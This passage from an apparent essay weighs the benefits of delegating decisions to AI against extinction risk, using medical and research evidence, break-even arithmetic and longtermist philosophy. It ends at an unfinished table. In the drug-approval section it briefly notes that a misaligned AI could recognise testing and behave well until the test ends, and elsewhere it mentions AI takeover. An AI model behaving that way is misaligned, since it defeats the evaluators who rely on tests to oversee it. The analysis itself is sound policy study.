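The comparison on the hard cases somewhat overstates the system's advantage over doctors. As IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out, the doctors in the study were generalists, while specialists or teams of specialists would normally handle such cases. A correct diagnosis also helps only if treatment follows and works. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in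 Boston, which should provide more evidence on this.

Even if the results apply fully to hospitals, they are weak evidence for delegation, because a diagnosis is advice. A doctor can read it, ask for the reasons and approve the next test. She will also sometimes overrule the system when it is right. Suppose doctors reject one in five of its correct diagnoses on the hard cases and fix none of its mistakes. Accuracy then falls from 83% to about 66%, which is still 30 points higher than doctors achieved alone. On those assumptions, advice provides 30 of the 47 points gained, and delegation would add the other 17. Better training for doctors might recover some of those 17 points without delegation.

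Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel found that a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors on real patients' cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). In one case, the model read a patient's records and correctly suspected that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms. A doctor could have followed up that suggestion in the ordinary way without handing over any authority.

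Delegation matters more where there's no doctor to approve the AI's decisions. A clinic with one nurse and 200 patients may have to choose between an AI that orders tests by itself and no diagnosis at all. But the clinic can get this benefit from a system that can only order tests from a fixed list, without anyone putting an AI in charge of a health service.

### Research is waiting on experiments

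The case for delegation is stronger in research than in medical diagnosis, because a doctor can review diagnoses one at a time, while a research programme running at an AI's speed would involve more decisions than anyone could approve. How much people lose by insisting on approval depends on whether those decisions are what limits the pace of research.

At the moment, the delay is often in later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that scientists save nearly seven hours a week on average by using AI. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that about 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to these later stages. For 41%, the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The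 scientists came from online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented. Giving an AI complete freedom to think up hypotheses would lengthen that backlog without testing any of it.

An AI could in principle run the experiments too if it had a laboratory. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds virtual automated labs, told Hall that machines can handle only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Existing automated labs can also be prohibitively expensive.

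Checking takes time as well. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours a week and spends a quarter of them checking would gain another hour and three-quarters by dropping every check. But much of that checking would still be needed under delegation. Codreanu gives the example of a predicted protein function. Somebody has to build the protein in a lab and test it in a living system to find out whether the prediction is true.

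Scientists also seem to check AI output less often than a rule requiring human sign-off would suggest. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 1,819 academics using ChatGPT followed up on its output after about a third of requests, and more often when the request took greater expertise. The true rate of checking is probably higher, because a scientist can check an answer without typing a follow-up. Still, people who work this way already work much faster with AI and still decide what to do next.

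#### What full automation might add

The case for a large loss depends on more capable AI than scientists have now. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) sets out scenarios for how much AI could increase research output on a fixed budget. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports these figures:

| Field | Current AI, widely adopted | AI does every non-physical step |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.96 times | 15–16 times |
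| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3–4 times |

Chemistry gains less because laboratory researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If that work takes as long as before and everything else takes no time, output rises 2.5-fold. Anthropic's figure is somewhat higher, presumably because in its model, faster analysis can replace some of the physical work.

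These are modelled scenarios, and *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, stresses that the researchers do not offer them as forecasts. The model also leaves out some costs of equipment and materials and doesn't fully account for the quality of the hypotheses. The gap between 1.41 and 3–4 is still a reason to take the loss seriously. If most of that gap depended on letting AI work without approval, AI limited to giving advice would deliver only a small part of what it could do for chemistry.

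Much of the benefit probably does not depend on delegation. It comes from the AI being more capable, and a person can approve a capable AI's plan for a month of analysis and read the results at the end. Some scientists already do something similar. In biology and biomedicine, 73.3% of sessions with Claude Science, Anthropic's specialised product, showed a high degree of autonomy, compared with 23.7% of sessions with ordinary Claude. This was autonomy in carrying out particular tasks, which is much less than running a research programme.

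Specialised tools are another route to the same benefits. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, has been very useful without anyone having to trust its motives. According to Codreanu and colleagues, surveyed scientists use specialised models about as much as coding assistants. Bostrom accepts that a major medical breakthrough, such as an effective treatment for ageing, could come from AI short of AGI or from specialised uses that don't require full deployment. He says this could considerably delay the best date for launching AGI, though he thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is decades away. Its probability matters a lot for *f*, but he doesn't estimate it.

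#### Trials, capacity and delivery

Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would bring death rates down quickly, because a promising drug still has to go through clinical trials and reach patients. A superintelligent AI could design better trials, but it would presumably still take time to see whether the patients lived longer.

If withholding delegation delays the start of work on a cure by a year, the cure arrives a year late, even if trials are slow. Suppose the cure takes ten years to test and distribute. The deaths in those ten years happen either way, but with the delay, the people the cure would have saved in the eleventh year die too. This loss is avoided only if something else, such as a specialised tool, finds the same cure in the meantime.

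A shortage of trial capacity is different. Suppose hospitals can test 100 drugs a year and already have 500 good candidates waiting. An AI that adds 1,000 candidates saves nobody for years, unless it also picks out the best ones or makes trials faster. Delivery also limits *f*, because a cure that reaches half the people who need it saves half the lives it could, however quickly an AI discovered it.

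### How much safety a year's delay has to buy

With *f* in hand, the cost of a year's delay can go into the same units as extinction risk. If the world has *N* people, the delay costs 0.0076*fN* lives. If it also lowers the probability of extinction by an amount *d*, it saves *dN* lives in expectation. The *N* cancels, so the delay saves lives on balance only if

*d* > 0.0076*f*

or, in percentage points, only if it cuts extinction risk by more than 0.76*f*.

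| Share of deaths averted, *f* | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed | Cut needed, relative to a starting risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 million | 0.76 points, or about one in 130 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 6.2 million | 0.076 points, or about one in 1,300 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 620,000 | 0.0076 points, or about one in 13,000 | 0.15% |

In the middle row, a year of waiting loses 6.2 million lives. If extinction risk starts at 5%, the delay has to lower it to about 4.92% to make up for that loss. That is a small improvement, but a year's delay would not achieve it if researchers learned nothing useful, or if rivals who did not wait took the same risk anyway. If the starting risk is only 0.5% and *f* is 1, a year's delay loses more lives than it saves in expectation, even if it removes the danger completely.

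The calculation leaves out future generations, and it treats permanent loss of control as harmless if nobody dies. Including either would make waiting look better. It also counts every death equally, which overstates the harm of waiting. Most people who die in a given year are old or ill, and preventing one of those deaths usually adds fewer years of life than the average person has left.

To count life-years instead, multiply the threshold by the years that each averted death would add and divide by the years that each person would lose to extinction. Bostrom puts the average remaining life at about 40 years. If each averted death adds ten years, the threshold falls from 0.76*f* to 0.19*f* points, and at *f* = 0.1 it is about one in 5,300. If the lives saved were mostly children with 60 years ahead of them, it would rise to 1.14*f*. (Radical life extension would raise both numbers, because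 extinction would also cost everyone else their extra centuries.)

Measuring in life-years lets us count other benefits too, and losing these may matter more than the deaths. AI might relieve chronic pain or depression, or make people richer. Suppose delegation would make a year of life 1% better for everyone. Across 8.2 billion people, a year without that improvement would lose the equivalent of 82 million years of healthy life. At *f* = 0.1 and ten years per death, the deaths account for 62 million life-years. Adding the two raises the threshold from 0.019 to about 0.044 points. So someone who thinks AI will do little for mortality can still think delay loses a lot, but has to show that these other gains also depend on delegation.

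### Protection against pandemics and war

The earlier break-even calculation does not cover delegation that would also reduce other dangers. If delegating would remove *g* percentage points a year of extinction risk from other causes, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts AI risk by more than 0.76*f* + *g* points. Suppose those other causes carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and delegation would halve it. Then *g* is 0.05, and at *f* = 0.1 the threshold rises from 0.076 to 0.126 points.

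Smaller disasters count toward *f*. A 1% annual chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people means a million expected deaths a year. An AI that halved this risk would save 500,000 lives a year on average, adding about 0.008 to *f*. This is small compared with ordinary disease, so the argument from protection depends mainly on dangers that could kill nearly everyone.

Bostrom suggests that aligned superintelligence could advise on the likely consequences of world-scale decisions, help countries coordinate to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. The first is advice, and the second is close to it, since governments would still have to agree to what the AI proposed. Against a bioweapon, specialised tools could detect unusual infections and design vaccines, while people decided whether to manufacture and distribute them.

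Delegation is most valuable where people are too slow to respond, as they might be against a swarm of drones or a cyberattack that spreads in seconds. But a system that can stop such an attack without human approval probably controls weapons or critical networks. Its worst possible action could be catastrophic, so delegating to it greatly increases *L*.

Bostrom also thinks the world might become more dangerous as AI approaches AGI, because specialised systems could spread the ability to make bioweapons or raise the stakes enough to trigger a major war. That would make a pause at that point more harmful. But when he doubled the background death rate in his model, the best pause was only modestly shorter. Some of those dangers come from people using AI that obeys them, which is a reason to restrict access to dangerous systems as well as to build protective ones.

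### The comparison with drug approval

Drug regulators face a similar choice, which helps explain why people may undercount the harm of holding back. If a heart drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year and a regulator asks for two more years of trials, 20,000 people die whom the drug would have saved. Their families probably never hear of the drug, and nobody can tell which patients on the usual treatment would have survived on the new one. If the regulator approves a drug that kills 500 people, doctors report the deaths, the families sue and newspapers print the names. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore refuse approval too often.

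The victims of a delay in delegating to AI would be just as hard to identify. At *f* = 0.1 there would be 6.2 million of them a year, and each would appear to have died of an ordinary disease. That's a good reason to do the arithmetic before deciding, but it doesn't show that AI companies are too cautious. A regulator earns nothing from the drugs it approves, whereas an AI company decides for itself how far to delegate its research and hopes to profit by moving faster, so its incentives may well push it to delegate too soon.

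The comparison with drug approval fails badly on reversibility. A regulator that approves 100 drugs and finds that one is deadly can withdraw it, compensate the victims where possible and keep the benefits of the other 99. If a company delegates broadly to AI 100 times and one delegation causes extinction, the benefits of the other 99 are lost too, and nobody is left to learn from the mistake. A misaligned AI, unlike a drug, could also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends.

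Refusal is partly reversible in both cases. A regulator can approve a drug next year that it rejected this year, and an AI company can delegate next year too. That would be too late for the people who died in the meantime, but everyone else could still benefit. The drug comparison therefore works best when delegation can also be reversed, as with systems like the diagnostic panel, which a hospital could switch off after a run of bad results. With such systems, the hospital should worry about refusing for too long roughly as much as a drug regulator should.

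## The longtermist case for accepting almost no extinction risk

The thresholds for a year's delay counted only people alive now. If earlier delegation would have prevented every death among them, a year's delay has to cut extinction risk by 0.76 percentage points to be worthwhile. Counting future people could change that threshold more than any other adjustment, because there could be so many of them.

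Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral consideration. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend a strong version, on which these effects matter most in the most important decisions people face today. By "far future" they mean everything more than about a century away. Applied to AI, the longtermist case has four premises:

1. The future could contain vastly more lives than the present does.
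2. Those lives count as much as ours, and would mostly be worth living.
3. Extinction would prevent all of them.
4. A delay of a few years would prevent almost none of them.

If all four are true, and people should choose by expected value, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than the benefits of hurrying.

### From Parfit's question to six in a billion

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to disagree. With today's population, the war that kills everyone would kill only 82 million more people than the 99% war. But those 82 million survivors could have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable, which Parfit put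 at a billion years or more. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes Parfit's passage and builds on it.

Bostrom estimates that Earth has room for 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million for every person alive today. He assumes that a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, and that each lives for about a century.

With 10¹⁶ lives at stake instead of 8.2 billion, a year's delay that costs the full 62 million lives is worthwhile when it cuts extinction risk by an amount *d* such that

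*d* > 62 million / 10¹⁶ ≈ 6.2 × 10⁻⁹

A year of safety work is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by about six in a billion, which is slightly less than the chance of tossing 27 heads in a row. If the risk starts at 5%, lowering it to 4.9999994% is enough.

Strictly, the calculation needs the expected number of future lives, and 10¹⁶ is only what the Earth could hold. If humanity has just a 1% chance of lasting that long, the expected number is around 10¹⁴ and the break-even rises to six in ten million. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of their own, and the break-even depends heavily on which one is right:

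| Expected lives at stake | Basis | Cut in extinction risk that repays a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion | People alive now | One in 130 |
| 10¹⁴ | Greaves and MacAskill's "restricted" estimate: life on Earth for about a million years | One in 1.6 million |
| 10¹⁶ | Bostrom: life on Earth for a billion years | One in 160 million |
| 10¹⁸ | Greaves and MacAskill's "low" estimate: equivalent to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system | One in 16 billion |
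| 10²⁴ | Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, which allows for settling the galaxy and for conscious software | One in 16 quadrillion |

The bottom rows depend on slim chances of enormous populations. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge this, so they also run their argument on the restricted estimate. The case against haste doesn't depend on space settlement, because even on the restricted estimate the break-even risk is more than 10,000 times lower than it is for people alive now.

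### How little a delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with what reads like an argument for rushing. Energy from stars that could support people is going unused. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, every second of delay in settling our supercluster loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. This seems to imply that speeding up technology by even a second would do more good than almost anything else a person could do.

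Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people could realistically cause last for years or decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of it is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one point is worth a delay of about that length. Bostrom's own figure is over ten million years.

If a one-year delay wasted an entire year of Bostrom's Earth-bound future, it would lose another ten million lives, and the break-even would rise from 6.2 to 7.2 in a billion. A delay could also shrink the future permanently, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. According to figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. So for a civilisation that spreads between galaxies, the break-even can't fall much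 below one in five billion, however many lives are at stake. The bottom two rows of the table ignore this loss.

Anyone who counts possible people must also count those whom AI would help bring into existence. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary and extension of a model by the economist Chad Jones, explains that population growth and extinction risk can be measured in the same units, since both change how many people there are. If AI carried a 1% annual risk of extinction but added 0.5% a year to the population, the effective risk would be 0.5%. This would be a strong reason to hurry if the extra people could exist only if we delegated early, but if the population would reach the same size a year later, delaying would keep most of the gain.

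A more serious difficulty, raised by Alexandrie and Eden (2025) in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, is that Parfit's comparison assumes humanity recovers from any disaster that leaves survivors. In several standard economic models of fertility, the population doesn't recover. Suppose a war kills half the people and destroys half the capital. Each survivor has as much to work with as before, so wages don't change and couples have as many children as they would have had anyway. The population then stays half as large as it would have been. Preventing that war is therefore worth half as much as preventing extinction, whereas on Parfit's assumption it is worth almost nothing by comparison.

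This reasoning also applies to the deaths that delay causes. Most people who die in a given year are too old to have more children. But suppose 3 million of the 62 million would have had families of ordinary size, and their descendants would have done the same. A year's delay would then make humanity about 0.04% smaller permanently, and the break-even risk would be around one in 2,700 instead of six in a billion.

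Longtermists can avoid this problem by assuming that population eventually reaches a ceiling set by land or energy. Later generations would then make up for any early loss, so a few million deaths now would make no difference to the total a million years from now. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ already assumes such a ceiling, because it multiplies habitable time by the number of people the Earth can sustain. The six-in-a-billion figure depends on the same assumption. Alexandrie and Eden note that economists generally think such ceilings have little effect on fertility today, although they might matter again in the very long run.

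### A low break-even is not a ban

People draw three different conclusions from the longtermist argument and often treat them as the same. The first is that delegation should be banned whenever extinction risk exceeds some fixed level. The second is only that even a very small reduction in extinction risk can justify delay. The third is that reducing extinction risk should take priority over other good causes.

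The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a fixed limit a "Faust parameter," meaning the highest probability of AI-caused extinction that a person would accept. Häggström reports that Aaronson sets his own at 2%. A limit of zero would be unworkable because even ordinary acts carry some risk. Häggström estimates that whenever he crosses a street, the chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe is above 10⁻³⁰. Aaronson defends 2% by arguing that AI might save us from the many other things that threaten to wipe us out. If so, the limit should change with the size of those threats and with what else could be done about them.

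Suppose dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, an aligned AI with broad powers would end them, and delegating today carries a 1% risk of extinction. If humanity never delegates, its chance of extinction is 9.5% over the next century alone. A longtermist with only those two options should delegate at once, even though a 1% risk is more than a million times larger than six in a billion. Now suppose two years of safety work would halve the AI risk to 0.5%. Waiting two years and then delegating carries a total risk of about 0.7%, so it is better than both other options.

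The six-in-a-billion figure is therefore how much a year's delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile, and a larger risk can still be worth taking if delay wouldn't reduce it by that much. The figure wouldn't work as a safety standard, because showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below six in a billion would take nearly 500 million independent trials without a failure. Bostrom also points out that when an analysis puts the probability of a disaster extremely low, the chance that the analysis is seriously flawed may easily be higher than its estimate. No developer could credibly report a risk that small. But a developer might be able to show that another year of work would cut the risk from 3% to 2%, which is more than enough to justify the delay.

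Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent ban on advanced AI might also cause an existential catastrophe. His definition includes permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never come close to the technology they could have had. One of his examples is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change.

Bostrom's own rule, "maxipok," is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of general concern for humanity, and says it doesn't always hold. It differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Bostrom says that under maximin we should all start partying, because extinction is possible whatever we do and we would have to plan as though it were certain.

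The case for giving priority to risk reduction depends on whether money and effort spent on it work. Greaves and MacAskill assume that there is at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. On the restricted estimate of future lives, every $100 of that spending does as much good as saving 100 lives, while $100 spent on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 lives. They admit that no hard evidence supports the AI figures. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, add that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, which leaves open how many of people's decisions longtermism should govern. A company could accept the tiny break-even and still have no longtermist reason to wait if its safety staff had nothing useful to do with the extra year.

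### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

If people choose by expected value, a probability, however small, can determine their choice if the prize is big enough. Many philosophers think this is a mistake, which they call fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how hard it is to avoid in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*.

A dying woman has a ticket that will give her one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving her ten happy years. She accepts, and keeps accepting further swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and her chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, she has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of an unimaginably long life, and she dies that night.

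Every swap looked like an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such gambles must be reckless, be timid, or reject transitivity. A reckless theory ranks the final ticket above the first. A timid theory at some point permits refusing a minute drop in probability, no matter how much bigger the prize gets. Transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

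A theory can be timid by capping how valuable any outcome can be, or by ignoring probabilities below some cut-off. Suppose a rescue plan has a 10% chance of going ahead, in which case it saves 1,000 people. A revised version has the same chance of going ahead and saves 10,000, except that 1% of the times it goes ahead, it malfunctions and saves 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. Each version seems clearly better than the one before. After 1,000 revisions, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people, and saves nobody if it malfunctions. Although timidity sounds like common sense, a timid theory may have to rank this plan no higher than the original.

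Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, finds other problems with rejecting fanaticism. For example, the ranking of two options today can depend on events in ancient Egypt that neither option affects. Tarsney, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, suggests a middle position on which some of these gambles have no definite ranking. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, and think the question is still open. Häggström is unwilling to forbid a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone based on expected value alone, even though it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

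A 1% or 10% risk of extinction is not tiny by any ordinary standard. Greaves and MacAskill observe that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks wearing a helmet or a seat belt is fanatical. A 1% risk is 10,000 times larger. Kokotajlo (2018) similarly argues in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is difficult to find a principle that undermines longtermist projects in general without also undermining seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

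The worry does apply to smaller choices. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $10,000 donation to AI safety cuts the risk of catastrophe by about one in ten billion, and someone could reasonably hesitate to give up a certain good for that. The worry also applies to the claim that a six-in-a-billion reduction in risk justifies a year's delay. But rejecting these extreme numbers doesn't raise the break-even back to 0.76 percentage points. Someone who ignores every change in risk smaller than one in a million still has a break-even 7,600 times lower than that. Someone who instead caps the value of the whole future at 1,000 times that of everyone now alive has a break-even of about one in 130,000.

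Häggström himself leaves future generations out of the argument. He thinks longtermism has a lot going for it but has come to see it as an impractical detour, since AI may threaten people alive today within years. That is sensible if the risk is as high as he believes, well into double digits in percentage terms. At a risk of 0.1%, though, counting future generations can change the answer, because if only present lives count, even removing the whole risk may not justify a year's delay.

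### If the danger never goes away

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, accepts nearly all of the longtermist's assumptions, including the use of expected value and the importance of possible people. He objects that if the world is dangerous, humanity can't expect a long future, so extinction would destroy less expected value.

In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, each century of human life is worth *v*, and each carries the same probability *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

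*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At *r* = 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and change nothing afterwards. (This *f* has nothing to do with the share of deaths averted.) Their chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which is this century plus the expected value of all the later ones. The cut is therefore worth

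*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

So removing this century's risk completely is worth exactly one extra century, however high or low *r* is, because people who survive this century face the same risk in the next.

The break-even for delay depends heavily on *r*. Suppose a century contains 10 billion lives. If *r* is 20%, survival is worth 50 billion lives, and a delay that loses 62 million lives must cut the risk by 0.12 percentage points, or about one in 800, to break even. That is only six times stricter than the threshold for people alive now. If *r* is 0.1%, the break-even is one in 160,000. In this model, high estimates of risk therefore make each percentage point of safety less valuable, even though people often cite them to show how urgent safety is.

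Thorstad tests several assumptions that could make reducing risk more valuable. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century instead of a tenth of one. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth four and a half centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century. None of these results is close to 10¹⁶ lives. In a companion paper, *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad argues that leading models leave out relevant factors and so inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude.

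The "time of perils" hypothesis is the one repair to the argument that works. It holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The table uses Thorstad's case of a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period. The third column gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, and the last column converts that value into a break-even, again assuming 10 billion lives a century.

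| Length of the dangerous period | Risk per century afterwards | Value of the cut | Cut in extinction risk that repays a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 0.01% | 160*v* | One in 1.3 million |
| 2 centuries | 0.1% | 16*v* | One in 130,000 |
| 10 centuries | 0.1% | 2.8*v* | One in 22,000 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1% | 0.4*v* | One in 3,100 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1% | 0.1*v* | One in 810 |

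The value falls quickly because people must survive the whole dangerous period to reach the safe one. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has that chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving Saturday, but the second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive Saturday, so they might do better to enjoy the day.

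Bostrom gives three reasons to expect risk to fall so far. Once people live in many self-sustaining space colonies, no disaster on a single planet can kill everyone. An advanced civilisation will also have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and it will have superintelligent advice on avoiding the dangers that remain.

Thorstad examines other arguments for the hypothesis and finds them too weak. Ord hopes that humanity will mature and acquire virtues such as unity. But India and China each already contain over 15% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would multiply the number of people either government cares about by less than seven. The longtermist needs risk to fall by a much larger factor. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies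 that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the main worries are about new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would prefer that the others pay for it.

The argument that matters most for delegation is that AI itself could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the other risks. Thorstad doesn't address it, for lack of space. If it is right, the danger might last decades instead of centuries, and a careful transition to AI would be enormously valuable. But permanent refusal would then be a terrible choice, because it would leave humanity in danger indefinitely. Someone who doubts that AI would make the world safe has less reason to delegate, but also has a much smaller expected future to protect. It would be inconsistent to assume a long, safe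 future when estimating the harm from misaligned AI but ignore AI's part in securing that future when estimating the harm from refusal.

### People who might never exist

Bostrom's calculation assumes that a life of a given length and quality has the same value whether or not the person already exists. But on a person-affecting view, nobody loses anything by never being born, so extinction is bad for the 8.2 billion people it kills, and the other 10¹⁶ lives are not counted.

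The Global Priorities Institute's summary of Greaves and MacAskill's argument accepts that extinction would not be so bad on such a view, but argues that longtermists can still improve the far future in other ways, such as by improving the lives of whoever does exist. That may be enough to defend longtermism, but not the six-in-a-billion break-even, which depends on counting it as a loss if future people are never born.

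Greaves and MacAskill have a further reply, which uses climate change. Nearly all the expected damage from warming will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will also change which people are born, because it changes who meets whom and when. If effects on such people created no obligations, governments would have hardly any duty to limit warming for their sake, and that seems clearly wrong. I

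think this gets them halfway.

The climate example shows that people should care how well future lives go, whoever turns out to live them. The argument about extinction depends on a different claim, that a future with nobody in it is worse than one full of happy people, which the example doesn't show.

Bostrom also offers reasons that don't depend on adding up lives. The philosopher Robert Adams sees humanity's future as a shared project to which we owe some loyalty, and many people feel a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. These are good reasons not to let history end, but they don't involve multiplying by 10¹⁶. Someone moved by them might think extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths alone. For her, a year's delay would break even if it lowered extinction risk by 0.076 percentage points, or about one in 1,300, which is a cautious threshold but far higher than six in a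 billion.

People who are unsure whether possible lives count could weight them by their confidence. At 1% confidence, 10¹⁶ lives count as 10¹⁴, and the break-even risk is still only six in ten million. But under this method, the theory with the biggest numbers wins almost regardless of how implausible it is. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who handles moral uncertainty by expected value, and gives any credence to a reckless theory, will end up reckless too. A longtermist who uses this reply therefore faces the problem of fanaticism again.

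### Whether the future will be good

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom treats it as a modest assumption that future lives would be worth living. Most people think present lives are usually worth living, and a civilisation able to settle other galaxies could presumably provide at least tolerable conditions, though it might not do so.

Moderate doubt about whether the future will be good makes little difference. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the future is good and a 40% chance that it is equally bad. The expected value falls to a fifth of what it was, so the break-even risk rises from about six to 31 in a billion. Whether the expected value is positive or negative matters much more than how large it is. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, finds that the value of preventing extinction depends on how one divides confidence between the total view,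 which adds up good and bad lives alike, and asymmetric views, which give more weight to the bad. If each bad life counts double, the same 60–40 odds make the expected value negative, and the longtermist argument favours extinction over survival.

Given this kind of uncertainty, Bostrom argues for keeping options open. We may not yet know what a good future looks like, and people with more knowledge and better judgment could work it out, but only if humanity survives. This argument is persuasive as long as those people would act on what they learned. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, describes a hypothetical permanent dictator who learns what is morally valuable and doesn't care, or who avoids learning it so as not to change. Survival would have little option value in that world. For the same reason, permanent loss of control to AI could be nearly as bad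 as extinction, even if everyone survived.

An AI takeover could also be better or worse than extinction. Greaves and MacAskill note that an AI that took over might settle other star systems with a vast workforce of other AIs, whose welfare would matter if they were conscious. How much a longtermist would lose from misalignment then depends on how those AIs fare, and nobody knows how to estimate that.

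The Forethought essay's main target is the idea that the future will be either wonderful or worthless, with little in between. If futures vary by degree, an action can matter by changing how good the future is as well as by changing whether there is one. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. An action that changes these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁ changes expected value by

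(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

In the essay's example, governments could eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but its authoritarian controls would make the future 5% less valuable forever. The 5% loss outweighs the 1% gain, so forming the government would be a mistake, even though maxipok recommends it.

The same calculation applies to how people withhold delegation. A permanent ban on advanced AI that needed such a government to enforce it would not be worth it at those numbers. The essay also lists international agreements to postpone AGI as one way to give people more time to deliberate before anything becomes permanent. A treaty that paused development for two years and then lapsed unless governments renewed it could lower the risk without making the means of enforcement permanent.

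## How much risk people alive today would have reason to accept

On a person-affecting view, extinction is as bad as 8.2 billion early deaths, but all of those people will eventually die anyway. If AI could make them much richer or let them live much longer, they might have reason to accept a large risk of dying early.

The 0.76-point threshold was for a year's delay. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each modeled how much risk people should accept if the only alternative is to do without the AI altogether, and their answers range from about 2% to 97%.

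### Extra income against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's income by 10% a year, five times the usual American growth rate. Each year of use also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can run the AI for as long as they like, then switch it off and keep their higher income for good. Jones says the 1% is made up, and he chose such fast growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

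Write *g* for the yearly growth and *δ* for the yearly risk. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Jones puts a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. A 1% risk of losing every future year then costs as much as a 6% cut in consumption, and the AI brings a 10% rise, so people should switch it on. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra spending, and *v* goes up. They should switch the AI off when *v* reaches 10.

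How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money adds less to well-being as a person gets richer, which economists describe with a number called *γ*. At *γ* = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. At *γ* = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at *γ* = 3, each adds a quarter as much.

| *γ* | Years of running the AI | Final income, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
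|---|---|---|---|
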